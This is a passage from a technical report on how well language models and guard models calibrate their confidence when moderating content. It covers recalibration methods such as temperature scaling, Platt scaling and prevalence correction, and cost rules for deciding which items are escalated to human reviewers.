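In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found a shift of this kind on news-site comments. The test ran an unnamed commercial model, which returns probabilities instead of text, on 142,658 comments. Most were selected so that the set would include many that raters disagreed on. The model's ECE was 0.25 over the whole set but 0.33 on a random sample of ordinary comments. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hu's, because Yadav compared the probabilities with the share of raters who called a comment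 toxic, not with a majority label. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters called the comment toxic.

### Which signal ranks errors best

Hu compared token probability, verbalized confidence and agreement among five sampled answers. In the table, a lower AURC means better routing, and the last column gives the AURC for ranking cases at random.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, verbalized | AURC, token | AURC, verbalized | AURC, sampling | AURC, random |
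|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 0.464 |

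For all six models, an operator who used ECE to choose between token probability and verbalized confidence would pick the worse one for routing, although the difference in AURC for Qwen2.5-7B was too small to mean much.

OLMo's verbalized confidence is well calibrated but hardly usable for routing. Its ECE of 0.040 is the best in the table, but its AURC of 0.305 is only slightly better than the 0.322 of a random order.

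Sampling agreement did little better than chance, achieving 6% to 17% of the possible improvement over a random order. Token probability achieved 49% to 70% for every model except OLMo. Sampling agreement is also the most expensive signal, so it makes sense only when no other signal is available, and these models could always state their confidence as a number.

Sampling agreement was also a weak predictor of errors in tests outside moderation. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Verbalized confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers reached only 0.765 and 0.790. Six of the models' 17 wrong answers had unanimous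 agreement, so a moderation system that relied on agreement would have accepted all six without human review.

Sampling might work better if the prompt also changed between runs. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), an earlier study of the three signals on implicit hate speech, measured agreement across different prompt patterns or examples, which can expose decisions that depend on the wording. Hu didn't test sampling with varied prompts.

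Sampling agreement and verbalized confidence both give many items the same score, which makes these comparisons harder. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A score cannot rank tied items, so the result depends partly on how the evaluator treats them.

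The effect can reverse a ranking. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared five signals from Qwen3-32B on four datasets of reviews, product searches and questions. They used a close relative of AURC that plots accuracy against the share of items rejected. Sampling agreement ranked first of the five when they drew straight lines between the few available thresholds, but last when they used steps. Steps are the right choice here, because straight lines assume thresholds that an operator can't set. With steps, token probability also scored higher than plain verbalized confidence (0.723 against 0.713), but it scored lower on the measure that Meyer and colleagues used (0.623 against 0.661). The advantage of token probability in Hu's moderation test may therefore not hold for every task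 or measure.

Tied scores also limit an operator's choice of threshold, even when the score is good. On movie reviews, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95%. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the reviews and left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting past 98% required the next threshold up, which rejected 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues avoided this jump by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced hundreds of different values and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of reviews rejected. The method can't be used with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

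### How many errors reach reviewers

AURC helps compare signals, but an operator will want to know how many mistakes reviewers would see. The table applies Hu's token-probability results to 10,000 items, half of them harmful, as in the test. At 80% coverage, reviewers get the 2,000 least confident decisions, and at 50% coverage they get 5,000.

| Model | Errors in 10,000 | Left at 80% coverage | Sent to reviewers | Left at 50% coverage | Sent to reviewers |
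|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,360 | 584 | 776 | 220 | 1,140 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,730 | 1,008 | 722 | 420 | 1,310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,050 | 1,096 | 954 | 420 | 1,630 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,550 | 1,672 | 878 | 600 | 1,950 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,220 | 2,320 | 900 | 1,235 | 1,985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,640 | 3,464 | 1,176 | 1,660 | 2,980 |

Qwen2.5-32B makes 1,360 errors when it decides all 10,000 items, an error rate of 13.6%. At 80% coverage, it decides 8,000 items and gets 584 wrong, an error rate of 7.3%. The other 776 errors are among the 2,000 items sent to reviewers, who would overturn 39% of the model's decisions on those items. A random sample of 2,000 items would contain about 272 errors.

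Reviewing another 3,000 items lowers the error rate among automated decisions to 4.4% (220 of 5,000). But reviewers find only 364 errors in those 3,000 items, a rate of 12%, which is slightly below the model's overall error rate and much lower than the rate in the first 2,000 items reviewed.

OLMo benefits much less. At 50% coverage it is still wrong on 24.7% of the automated items, which leaves 1,235 errors. It raises only about 490 false alarms across all 10,000 items, so at least 745 of the remaining errors must be harmful items that it let through with above-average confidence. Reviewers find errors in 40% of the 5,000 items sent to them, but they would find errors in 32% of a random sample. A high rate of overturned decisions doesn't prove that the confidence score is working unless it is clearly higher than the rate for a random sample of the same model's decisions.

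Part of OLMo's problem is that its confidence is not comparable between datasets. When Hu took the most confident half of each dataset separately, OLMo's error rate fell to 19.3%, while the error rates of most of the other models changed little. An operator could get a similar gain with OLMo by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of content.

The ranking can also make up for lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B makes 320 more errors than Gemma when both are fully automated, but at 50% coverage each leaves 420 errors. A platform with enough reviewers to check half its items would therefore have no reason to prefer Gemma based on total errors.

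All these counts hold only if reviewers always match the reference label and the mix of items is balanced. Hu released every model's decisions and confidence scores, so an operator can recompute the curves with less weight on the harmful items.

### Guard models

Hu ran four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out Ethics because moral judgments are outside what these models are for.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC |
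|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average, but even without it the general-purpose models' false-alarm rate would be about 23%, higher than any guard's. Two of the guards missed far more harmful content than the average general-purpose model. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful exchanges in BeaverTails. It was also the only guard whose confidence ranked errors worse than the general-purpose average.

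WildGuard has the best all-round figures, but both it and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the test datasets that share their names. For pairs of guard and test dataset without documented overlap, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, still well below 0.205.

The guards' advantage doesn't carry over to ordinary comments. Yadav tested five open guards on 435 news-site comments and measured how often a toxic comment got a higher harm score than a non-toxic one. Chance would give 50%. Llama Guard 3 scored 57% and WildGuard 72%. ShieldGemma did better, with 82% for the 9B version and 83% for the 2B version, although the 9B version had the highest miss rate in Hu's test. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored 95%, but it had been trained on this comment collection. Yadav attributes the guards' weaker results to developers tuning them to catch clear violations,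 while many of these comments are borderline.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on posts from Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, a Llama guard model had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from had a score of 0.44. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful posts caught (recall). Giving the guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A platform should therefore test a guard model on its own users' posts, even if the model did well on chatbot conversations.

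### When harmful items are rare or misses are costly

The best model also depends on how common harmful items are and how much a miss costs. Hu compared the six general-purpose models with the formula

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of items that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most conditions. OLMo was best when at most 5% of items were harmful, and Gemma when harmful items were common and misses expensive.

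Among 10,000 posts of which 500 are harmful, OLMo would raise 931 false alarms and miss about 270 harmful posts, for a total of roughly 1,200 errors. Qwen2.5-32B would make about 1,810 errors, almost all of them false alarms. OLMo does better in this comparison because it flags so few posts, but a program that never flagged anything would make only 500 errors. If both kinds of error count the same, the platform would do better without OLMo.

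Few platforms would consider a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke equally bad. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the weighted error total is 5,000 for never flagging, about 3,640 for OLMo and about 2,200 for Qwen2.5-32B. The best option also depends on which models are compared. Hu excluded gpt-4.1-mini from the ranking, but it had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than OLMo, so OLMo could not beat it at any prevalence or weighting. With the same tenfold weighting, gpt-4.1-mini's total would be about 1,790, lower than Qwen's.

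These calculations hold each model's decisions fixed. A platform can also move the threshold for flagging to get fewer false alarms but more misses, or the reverse. Setting that threshold is part of deciding which items go to reviewers.

### Real posts and stronger models

Hu's items are in English, and each is judged without a longer conversation or thread. Hu reports no separate results by dialect or social group, so the test can't show whether a model is confidently wrong about, for example, one community's slang. Some of the harmless items are deliberately difficult, which probably raises the false-alarm rates.

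Results from Majumdar and colleagues show how much the choice of harmless items matters. In their study, people judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.58 on these posts, so it caught about 16 of the 27 harmful posts and flagged about 35 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of less than 4%. On another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, people judged 83.7% harmful. GPT-5.6's precision was 0.87 there, even though it flagged about three quarters of the posts that people considered harmless. Bluesky's own system or moderators had already misjudged those harmless posts, so they were unusually difficult.

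Google's Gemini 3.5 did better on the random posts, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The sample had only 27 harmful posts, so the difference in recall between the two models amounts to two or three posts. These results measure the models' decisions and do not test their confidence scores.

The best evidence about confidence on real posts comes from Mazzoni and Failla's tests of Jev, the model that returns a fixed choice and a confidence value. Its result on Bluesky was the best of several. The last column of the table shows the chance that a correct decision has higher confidence than a wrong one.

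| Posts | Correct overall | Share with confidence of at least 0.8 | Correct among those | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, safe or unsafe | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 0.82 |
| Twitter, offensive or not | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% | 0.72 |
| Reddit, six large communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% | 0.70 |
| Reddit, full test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 0.66 |
| HateXplain, offensive or normal | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 0.63 |

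Jev's confidence helped predict wrong decisions in every test, but the same threshold gave very different error rates. At a confidence of 0.8 or more, about one automated decision in 18 was wrong on Bluesky and one in three on the full Reddit set. The Reddit task, naming the exact rule a comment breaks, is harder, but an operator who reused one platform's threshold on another could still badly misjudge the error rate.

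Yadav asked 14 stronger general-purpose models for a written probability that a comment was toxic. ECE ranged from 0.050 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.189 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.072, Grok 4.6 at 0.128 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.132. All of these models reasoned at a high setting before answering. The results suggest that newer models can still be noticeably miscalibrated. However, the test used only 56 comments, an average of about six in each of ten bins, so small differences between the models mean little.

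Yadav's comparison does not test whether the 14 models were less confident when they were wrong, and its 56 comments would be too few for that test. A model that is right on 85% of them makes only eight errors, whereas Jev made about 490 on the Bluesky posts. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Hu's released prompts and item lists could be used to test those models, but a model that was right on 95% of the 1,400 items would make only about 70 errors, so testing whether its confidence predicts its errors would require a larger or harder set.

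## Correcting overconfident scores

All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. An operator who has some labeled items can correct overconfident scores without retraining the model. The usual method is temperature scaling, which fits a single number to those items. It can make the scores usable as probabilities, but it can't improve how well they rank the model's answers by likelihood of error. It also works badly if the labeled items differ from the posts the model will judge.

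### Temperature scaling

A language model first computes a raw number, or logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a number T before that conversion. In a two-way decision, only the difference between the two logits matters. That difference equals the log-odds of the flag probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the corrected probability p′ satisfies

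ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × ln(p / (1 − p))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves it toward 0 or 1. The calculation is the same as for the temperature setting that controls a model's randomness, but the operator applies it to recorded probabilities after the model has answered. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that starting from the probabilities gives the same result as starting from the logits, so the operator doesn't need the logits.

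For Qwen2.5-32B, Hu fitted a temperature of 5.9. A stated confidence of 0.99 has log-odds of ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60. Dividing by 5.9 gives 0.78, and converting back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.78), or about 0.69. Similarly, 0.95 becomes 0.62 and 0.9999 becomes 0.83. The model was right on 86% of items, but a decision needs a raw confidence of about 0.99998 to get a corrected confidence of 0.86.

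To fit T, the operator finds the value that minimizes the average of −ln(probability given to the reference label) over a set of labeled items. This penalty is severe for confident errors. At a confidence of 0.99, it is 4.61 for a wrong decision and 0.01 for a right one. At 0.69, the penalties are about 1.17 and 0.37. For a model that made every decision at 0.99, lowering every confidence to 0.69 would reduce the average penalty if at least about one decision in ten was wrong.

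Mattei and Loureiro prove that the best temperature is unique if the model makes at least one error on the labeled items. If it makes none, the penalty keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes every confidence toward 100%. An accurate model can make no errors on a small sample. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time has about a 13% chance of making none on 100 items. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction cannot raise confidence.

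Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items, about 700, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The table shows averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction | 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5 times | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0 times | 0.68 |
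| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1 times | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0 times | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8 times | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2 times | 0.63 |

Even after the correction, Llama's ECE was 0.118. A temperature treats both decisions alike, but Llama's main fault was flagging nearly everything. Platt scaling can address such a bias because it adds a shift b to the log-odds as well as rescaling them:

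ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

### Why the decisions and the ranking stay the same

Dividing log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign, so each flag probability stays on the same side of 0.5. Every false alarm and miss therefore remains. The division also keeps posts in the same order of confidence. If the operator escalates the least confident 20% of posts, reviewers get the same posts before and after the correction, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) doesn't change.

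If an operator automates every decision at or above a fixed threshold of 0.90, correcting Qwen2.5-32B's scores sends many more posts to reviewers, because a decision must now have a raw confidence of about 0.999998 to qualify. The operator can undo this by lowering the threshold, but the threshold now corresponds to an approximate error rate.

The order can change in two situations. If an operator fits one temperature for threats and another for spam, a threat and a spam post may swap places in a shared queue. The order can also change when there are more than two possible answers. In the earlier entropy example, post A had probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and post B had 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13. B has the higher top probability at first, but a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.41 and A's only to 0.53, which puts A ahead.

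Platt scaling can change both the model's decisions and how they rank by confidence. A shift toward "do not flag" lowers confidence in flags, raises confidence in decisions not to flag, and reverses the flags with scores closest to 0.5.

None of these corrections can separate items that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two small guard models that read both text and images. One returned a probability directly, and scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The other reasoned first, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of exactly zero or one. When its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

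### How badly guard models are calibrated

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of calibration in moderation and of ways to improve it. They tested nine guard models, all from 2024 or earlier, on twelve public benchmarks. All nine judged chatbots' replies, and six could also judge users' prompts: three generations of Llama-Guard, two versions of Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard.

Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. On replies it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a guard built on Llama 2. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Most of the guards were overconfident, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards were not.

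Calibration was worst on jailbreak prompts. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged about 51% across six guard models on adversarial HarmBench prompts, compared with about 20% across nine guard models on the replies. Long prompts didn't explain the high error, since ECE was also high on the shortest ones.

On these adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify well and still give misleading confidence scores. Overconfidence can't explain most of this calibration error, because that F1 means at most 13.4% of decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If the two figures cover the same prompts, more than 21 of the 35 points must come from WildGuard being less confident than its accuracy justified. Raising the temperature makes underconfidence worse, which may be why temperature scaling only reduced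 the ECE to 34.3%.

### Correcting without labels

Liu and colleagues also tested two corrections that need no labeled items. Both are meant to estimate and remove a model's general bias toward one answer.

Contextual calibration estimates this preference from an input with no content. The operator sends the guard a single space, records the probability of each answer, and divides the probabilities for real items by those values:

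p′(y) = [p(y | x) / p(y | space)] / Σ [p(y′ | x) / p(y′ | space)]

Here x is the item, y is an answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. When given only a space as input, WildGuard assigned 99.5% to "safe" and 0.5% to "unsafe". If it gives a real prompt a 5% probability of being unsafe, the correction divides 0.05 by 0.005 and 0.95 by 0.995, and the result is a 91% probability of being unsafe, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

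Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the guard's average probabilities over a batch of M unlabeled items:

p′(y) = [p(y | x) / b(y)] / Σ [p(y′ | x) / b(y′)], where b(y) = (1/M) Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ)

This correction treats any lopsided average as bias. On a platform where almost all posts are harmless, a low average flag probability is correct. If the average is 2%, the correction raises a post's flag probability from 10% to about 84%.

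The table gives average ECE on prompts, in percent. Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so the last two columns give averages for the other five.

| Guard | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Contextual | Batch | Five mixed sets, no correction | Five mixed sets, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
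| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE across seven prompt sets for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it works well for prompts. On the five sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, however, it helped only two guards. The other two sets are entirely harmful, so a program that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them, and contextual calibration moved guards biased toward "safe" closer to that behavior. It reduced WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation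 set, which is about two thirds harmless. On replies, it made calibration worse for seven of the nine guards and nearly tripled MD-Judge's ECE, from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. It failed where the labels were most uneven. Llama-Guard 3's ECE rose from 7.6% to 24.9% on SimpleSafetyTests, and the permissive Aegis guard's rose from 8.2% to 27.9% on ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are harmful. On BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, where roughly half the replies are harmful, batch calibration usually made little difference or helped slightly.

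Contextual calibration also performed poorly in a test of newer models. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) applied it to Jev, two other models that return fixed choices, and two general models from the Qwen3.5 family. It lowered every model's Macro-F1 (the average F1 over the classes) by 7.6 to 27.0 points on hate speech and financial sentiment.

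### Why a borrowed temperature gained so little

Temperature scaling also did little for Liu and colleagues' guards on prompts, although it cut calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's test. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used it on every dataset. Most of the small average improvement came from XSTest. On the other six prompt sets, scaling changed average ECE by between −0.7 and +1.0 percentage points, and calibration worsened for three of the six guards. It worked better on replies, lowering ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of nine guards.

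The right temperature depends on the model's error rate, which varies between datasets. Llama-Guard 2 was wrong on about 10% of XSTest prompts but 21% of WildGuard's, so a temperature that lowers its confidence enough for XSTest leaves it much too high for WildGuard. Liu and colleagues checked this by refitting the temperature for the three Llama-Guard models on just 100 items from WildGuard's own training data.

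| Guard | Prompts: no correction | XSTest temperature | WildGuard temperature | Replies: no correction | XSTest temperature | WildGuard temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

These 100 labels reduced ECE by 18% to 30%, much more than the borrowed temperature did but far less than in Hu's test. Hu had about seven times as many labels, and the fitting and test halves contained the same mix of datasets. The guards' errors were also lopsided. Llama-Guard missed 61% of WildGuard's harmful prompts but flagged only 2% of the harmless ones. A single temperature can't lower its confidence in "safe" without also lowering its confidence in "unsafe". The search range may also have limited the improvement,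 because Liu and colleagues tried temperatures only up to 5 and five of Hu's six models needed higher ones.

### When harmful posts are rare

A score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set will still be too high on a platform where harmful posts are much rarer. Suppose that half the items in a test set are harmful, and that nine in ten items with a flag probability of 0.90 are harmful. If only 1% of the platform's posts are harmful, there are 99 harmless posts for each harmful one, compared with one in the test set. Posts with a flag probability of 0.90 will then include nine harmful ones for every 99 harmless ones, so only 9 in 108, or about 8%, will be harmful.

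Bayes' rule gives the general correction. The odds that a post is harmful are the odds before anyone reads it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. If the text evidence stays the same, only the starting odds need replacing. With π_test for the harmful share in the labeled items and π_live for the share on the platform, the correction is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(π_live / (1 − π_live)) − ln(π_test / (1 − π_test))

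For p = 0.90, the first term is 2.20. A live share of 1% contributes −4.60 and a balanced test set contributes zero, so the corrected log-odds are −2.40, a probability of about 0.08. A post needs a test-set probability of 0.99 to reach a corrected probability of 0.50.

The correction for prevalence assumes that the scores were right on the test set, so it should follow temperature scaling. Temperature scaling lowers a raw flag probability of 0.99 from Qwen2.5-32B to 0.69, and the correction then lowers it to 0.02 if 1% of content is harmful. The final figure is plausible because the model's error rates in Hu's test imply that only about one in 21 of its flags would be correct at this prevalence.

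Unlike temperature scaling, this correction changes which posts are flagged and which are sent to reviewers. The post that scored 0.90 is no longer flagged, because it is now 92% likely to be harmless. A post that scored 0.50, which had seemed the most uncertain, is now 99% likely to be harmless, and the most uncertain posts are those that scored around 0.99. If a platform escalated posts with uncorrected scores near 0.50, almost all the posts it sent to reviewers would be harmless.

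The formula assumes that harmful and harmless posts on the platform resemble the harmful and harmless items in the test set, respectively. Test sets with deliberately difficult harmless items, such as XSTest, break this assumption, so the corrected probabilities will probably be too low for many real violations.

An operator who doesn't know the live share can estimate it from unlabeled posts. Iqbal and colleagues tested a method that starts with the share of each class implied by a model's average probabilities on earlier posts. The method applies the correction to new posts using a guess at the new shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimated shares settle. They tested it on HateXplain, a set of posts that people labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal, and resampled the posts to create many class mixes.

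Jev's average ECE over these mixes fell only from 0.271 to 0.254. Also fitting a temperature and a shift for each class on 1,921 labeled posts lowered it to 0.071. Most of Jev's error did not come from the changing mix, since its ECE was already 0.279 on the original test set. The changes in mix were mostly moderate and involved three classes. A drop in harmful content from half of all items to 1% would have a far larger effect.

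### Training a model to be less overconfident

A developer who can retrain the model may be able to prevent overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation set.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the reference label directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its reasoning and then a label, and received a reward of 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. Reinforcement learning produced more accurate models in most comparisons, but their confidence stayed near 100%.

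Yaldiz and colleagues traced this to the word that states the decision. Before training, they sampled 64 answers to each training prompt, and in 95% to almost 100% of them the decision word had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, but there were hardly any cautious ones to strengthen. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label, taken from a different prompt. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. This fits the earlier point that, once a model has reasoned, the label's probability mostly reflects the reasoning.

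Their remedy leaves the reward for the reasoning in place but trains the decision word separately. If the answer is right, the target probability for the chosen label is 1. If the answer is wrong, the target is an even split, or 0.5 for each label in a two-way decision. The target never goes below an even split because a lower target might lead the model to state the opposite of what its reasoning concluded.

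| Qwen3 model | Correct: fine-tuning | Correct: ordinary RL | Correct: calibration-aware RL | ECE: fine-tuning | ECE: ordinary RL | ECE: calibration-aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 83.7% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| 4B | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| 8B | 88.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The table covers the remaining prompts in OpenAI's moderation set (RL is reinforcement learning). On XSTest, which the models had not trained on, the new method reduced ECE from ordinary RL's 20.2% to 15.5%, from 12.2% to 8.9% and from 13.5% to 6.4%. All these results are somewhat optimistic, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its score on the test set.

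For the 8B model, plain fine-tuning seems the better choice on OpenAI's set. It was 0.4 points less accurate, but it had a much lower ECE and needed no reasoning text. Correcting scores after training also lowered ECE more than the new training method alone. The correction, isotonic regression, replaces each score with an observed success rate and never maps a higher score to a lower rate. On OpenAI's set, it reduced the ECE of ordinary reinforcement learning to between 4.1% and 4.9%. Combining it with the new method gave 2.8% to 3.8%.

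These figures don't show whether the new method sends more errors to reviewers. Unlike temperature scaling, retraining could improve how well confidence scores rank errors below correct decisions, but Yaldiz and colleagues didn't measure that ranking, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee an improvement.

A different training objective may also help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a guard trained as a text generator instead of a direct classifier. It had the lowest average ECE in the paper's comparison, 0.0875, and made relatively few errors at confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard was one of the strongest classifiers in the same comparison, but its confidence was less reliable.

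### Choosing a method

The choice of correction method depends mostly on how many labeled posts the operator has from the service where the model will run. The numbers below are rough, because none of these studies compared all the methods at several sample sizes or tested the strongest models of late 2026.

| Labeled posts from the service | What to do |
|---|---|
| None | Use the scores only to rank posts, and escalate a fixed share. Do not treat them as probabilities, and do not borrow a temperature or apply contextual or batch calibration unchecked. |
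| About 100 | Fit one temperature and keep it at 1 or above. |
| Several hundred | Fit a temperature and a shift (Platt scaling) if errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. |
| A thousand or more | Try isotonic regression or separate corrections for different kinds of content, and consider fine-tuning a model. |

Fine-tuning may be worthwhile earlier than the table suggests. In Iqbal and colleagues' hate-speech test, Qwen3.5-4B overtook Jev by 7.0 points of Macro-F1 after training on 100 labeled posts. However, they used another 1,921 labeled posts to choose the best saved version, so they used 2,021 in total.

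If the model returns only a written score from 1 to 10, the operator can replace each score with the share of decisions at that score that were correct. If 84% of the decisions scored 9 were correct, 9 becomes 0.84. The operator needs to group rare scores with neighboring ones, or a few posts will determine the replacement value.

Rare violations make it harder to collect useful labels. If 1% of posts are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about five violations, too few for a reliable fit. An operator can label extra posts with high flag scores, provided each post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A post that was ten times as likely to be sampled gets a tenth of the weight. The weighted sample then matches the live mix, so the operator should not also apply the log-odds correction. That correction is necessary if the sample was deliberately balanced and left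 unweighted. In either case, the operator should keep some labeled posts out of the fit and use them to test the corrected scores.

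## Deciding which items go to human reviewers

Once a model's scores approximate real probabilities, an operator can decide which items to escalate by weighing the paid staff time a review takes against the risk of error if the model's decision goes unreviewed. The better choice depends on how likely an error is and what kind of error it would be.

### The cost rule

Suppose that every error costs the platform the same amount and that reviewers never make mistakes. If a decision has a probability e of being wrong, acting on it costs e × C_error on average, while a review costs C_review. Review is therefore cheaper when

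e > C_review / C_error

If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $5, the platform should review every decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With calibrated scores, that means every decision with confidence below 90%.

This is Chow's rule, from the 1950s and 1970, with prices added. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.80, an item is treated the same way whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Scores therefore need to be accurate near the threshold, but errors elsewhere do little harm unless they move an item across it.

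Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong on a share h of such items, a review costs C_review + h × C_error, and the rule becomes

e > C_review / C_error + h

If reviewers are wrong 6% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 16%. The relevant error rate, h, is the reviewers' rate on doubtful items, which is probably higher than their average over everything they see.

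### Separate thresholds for misses and false alarms

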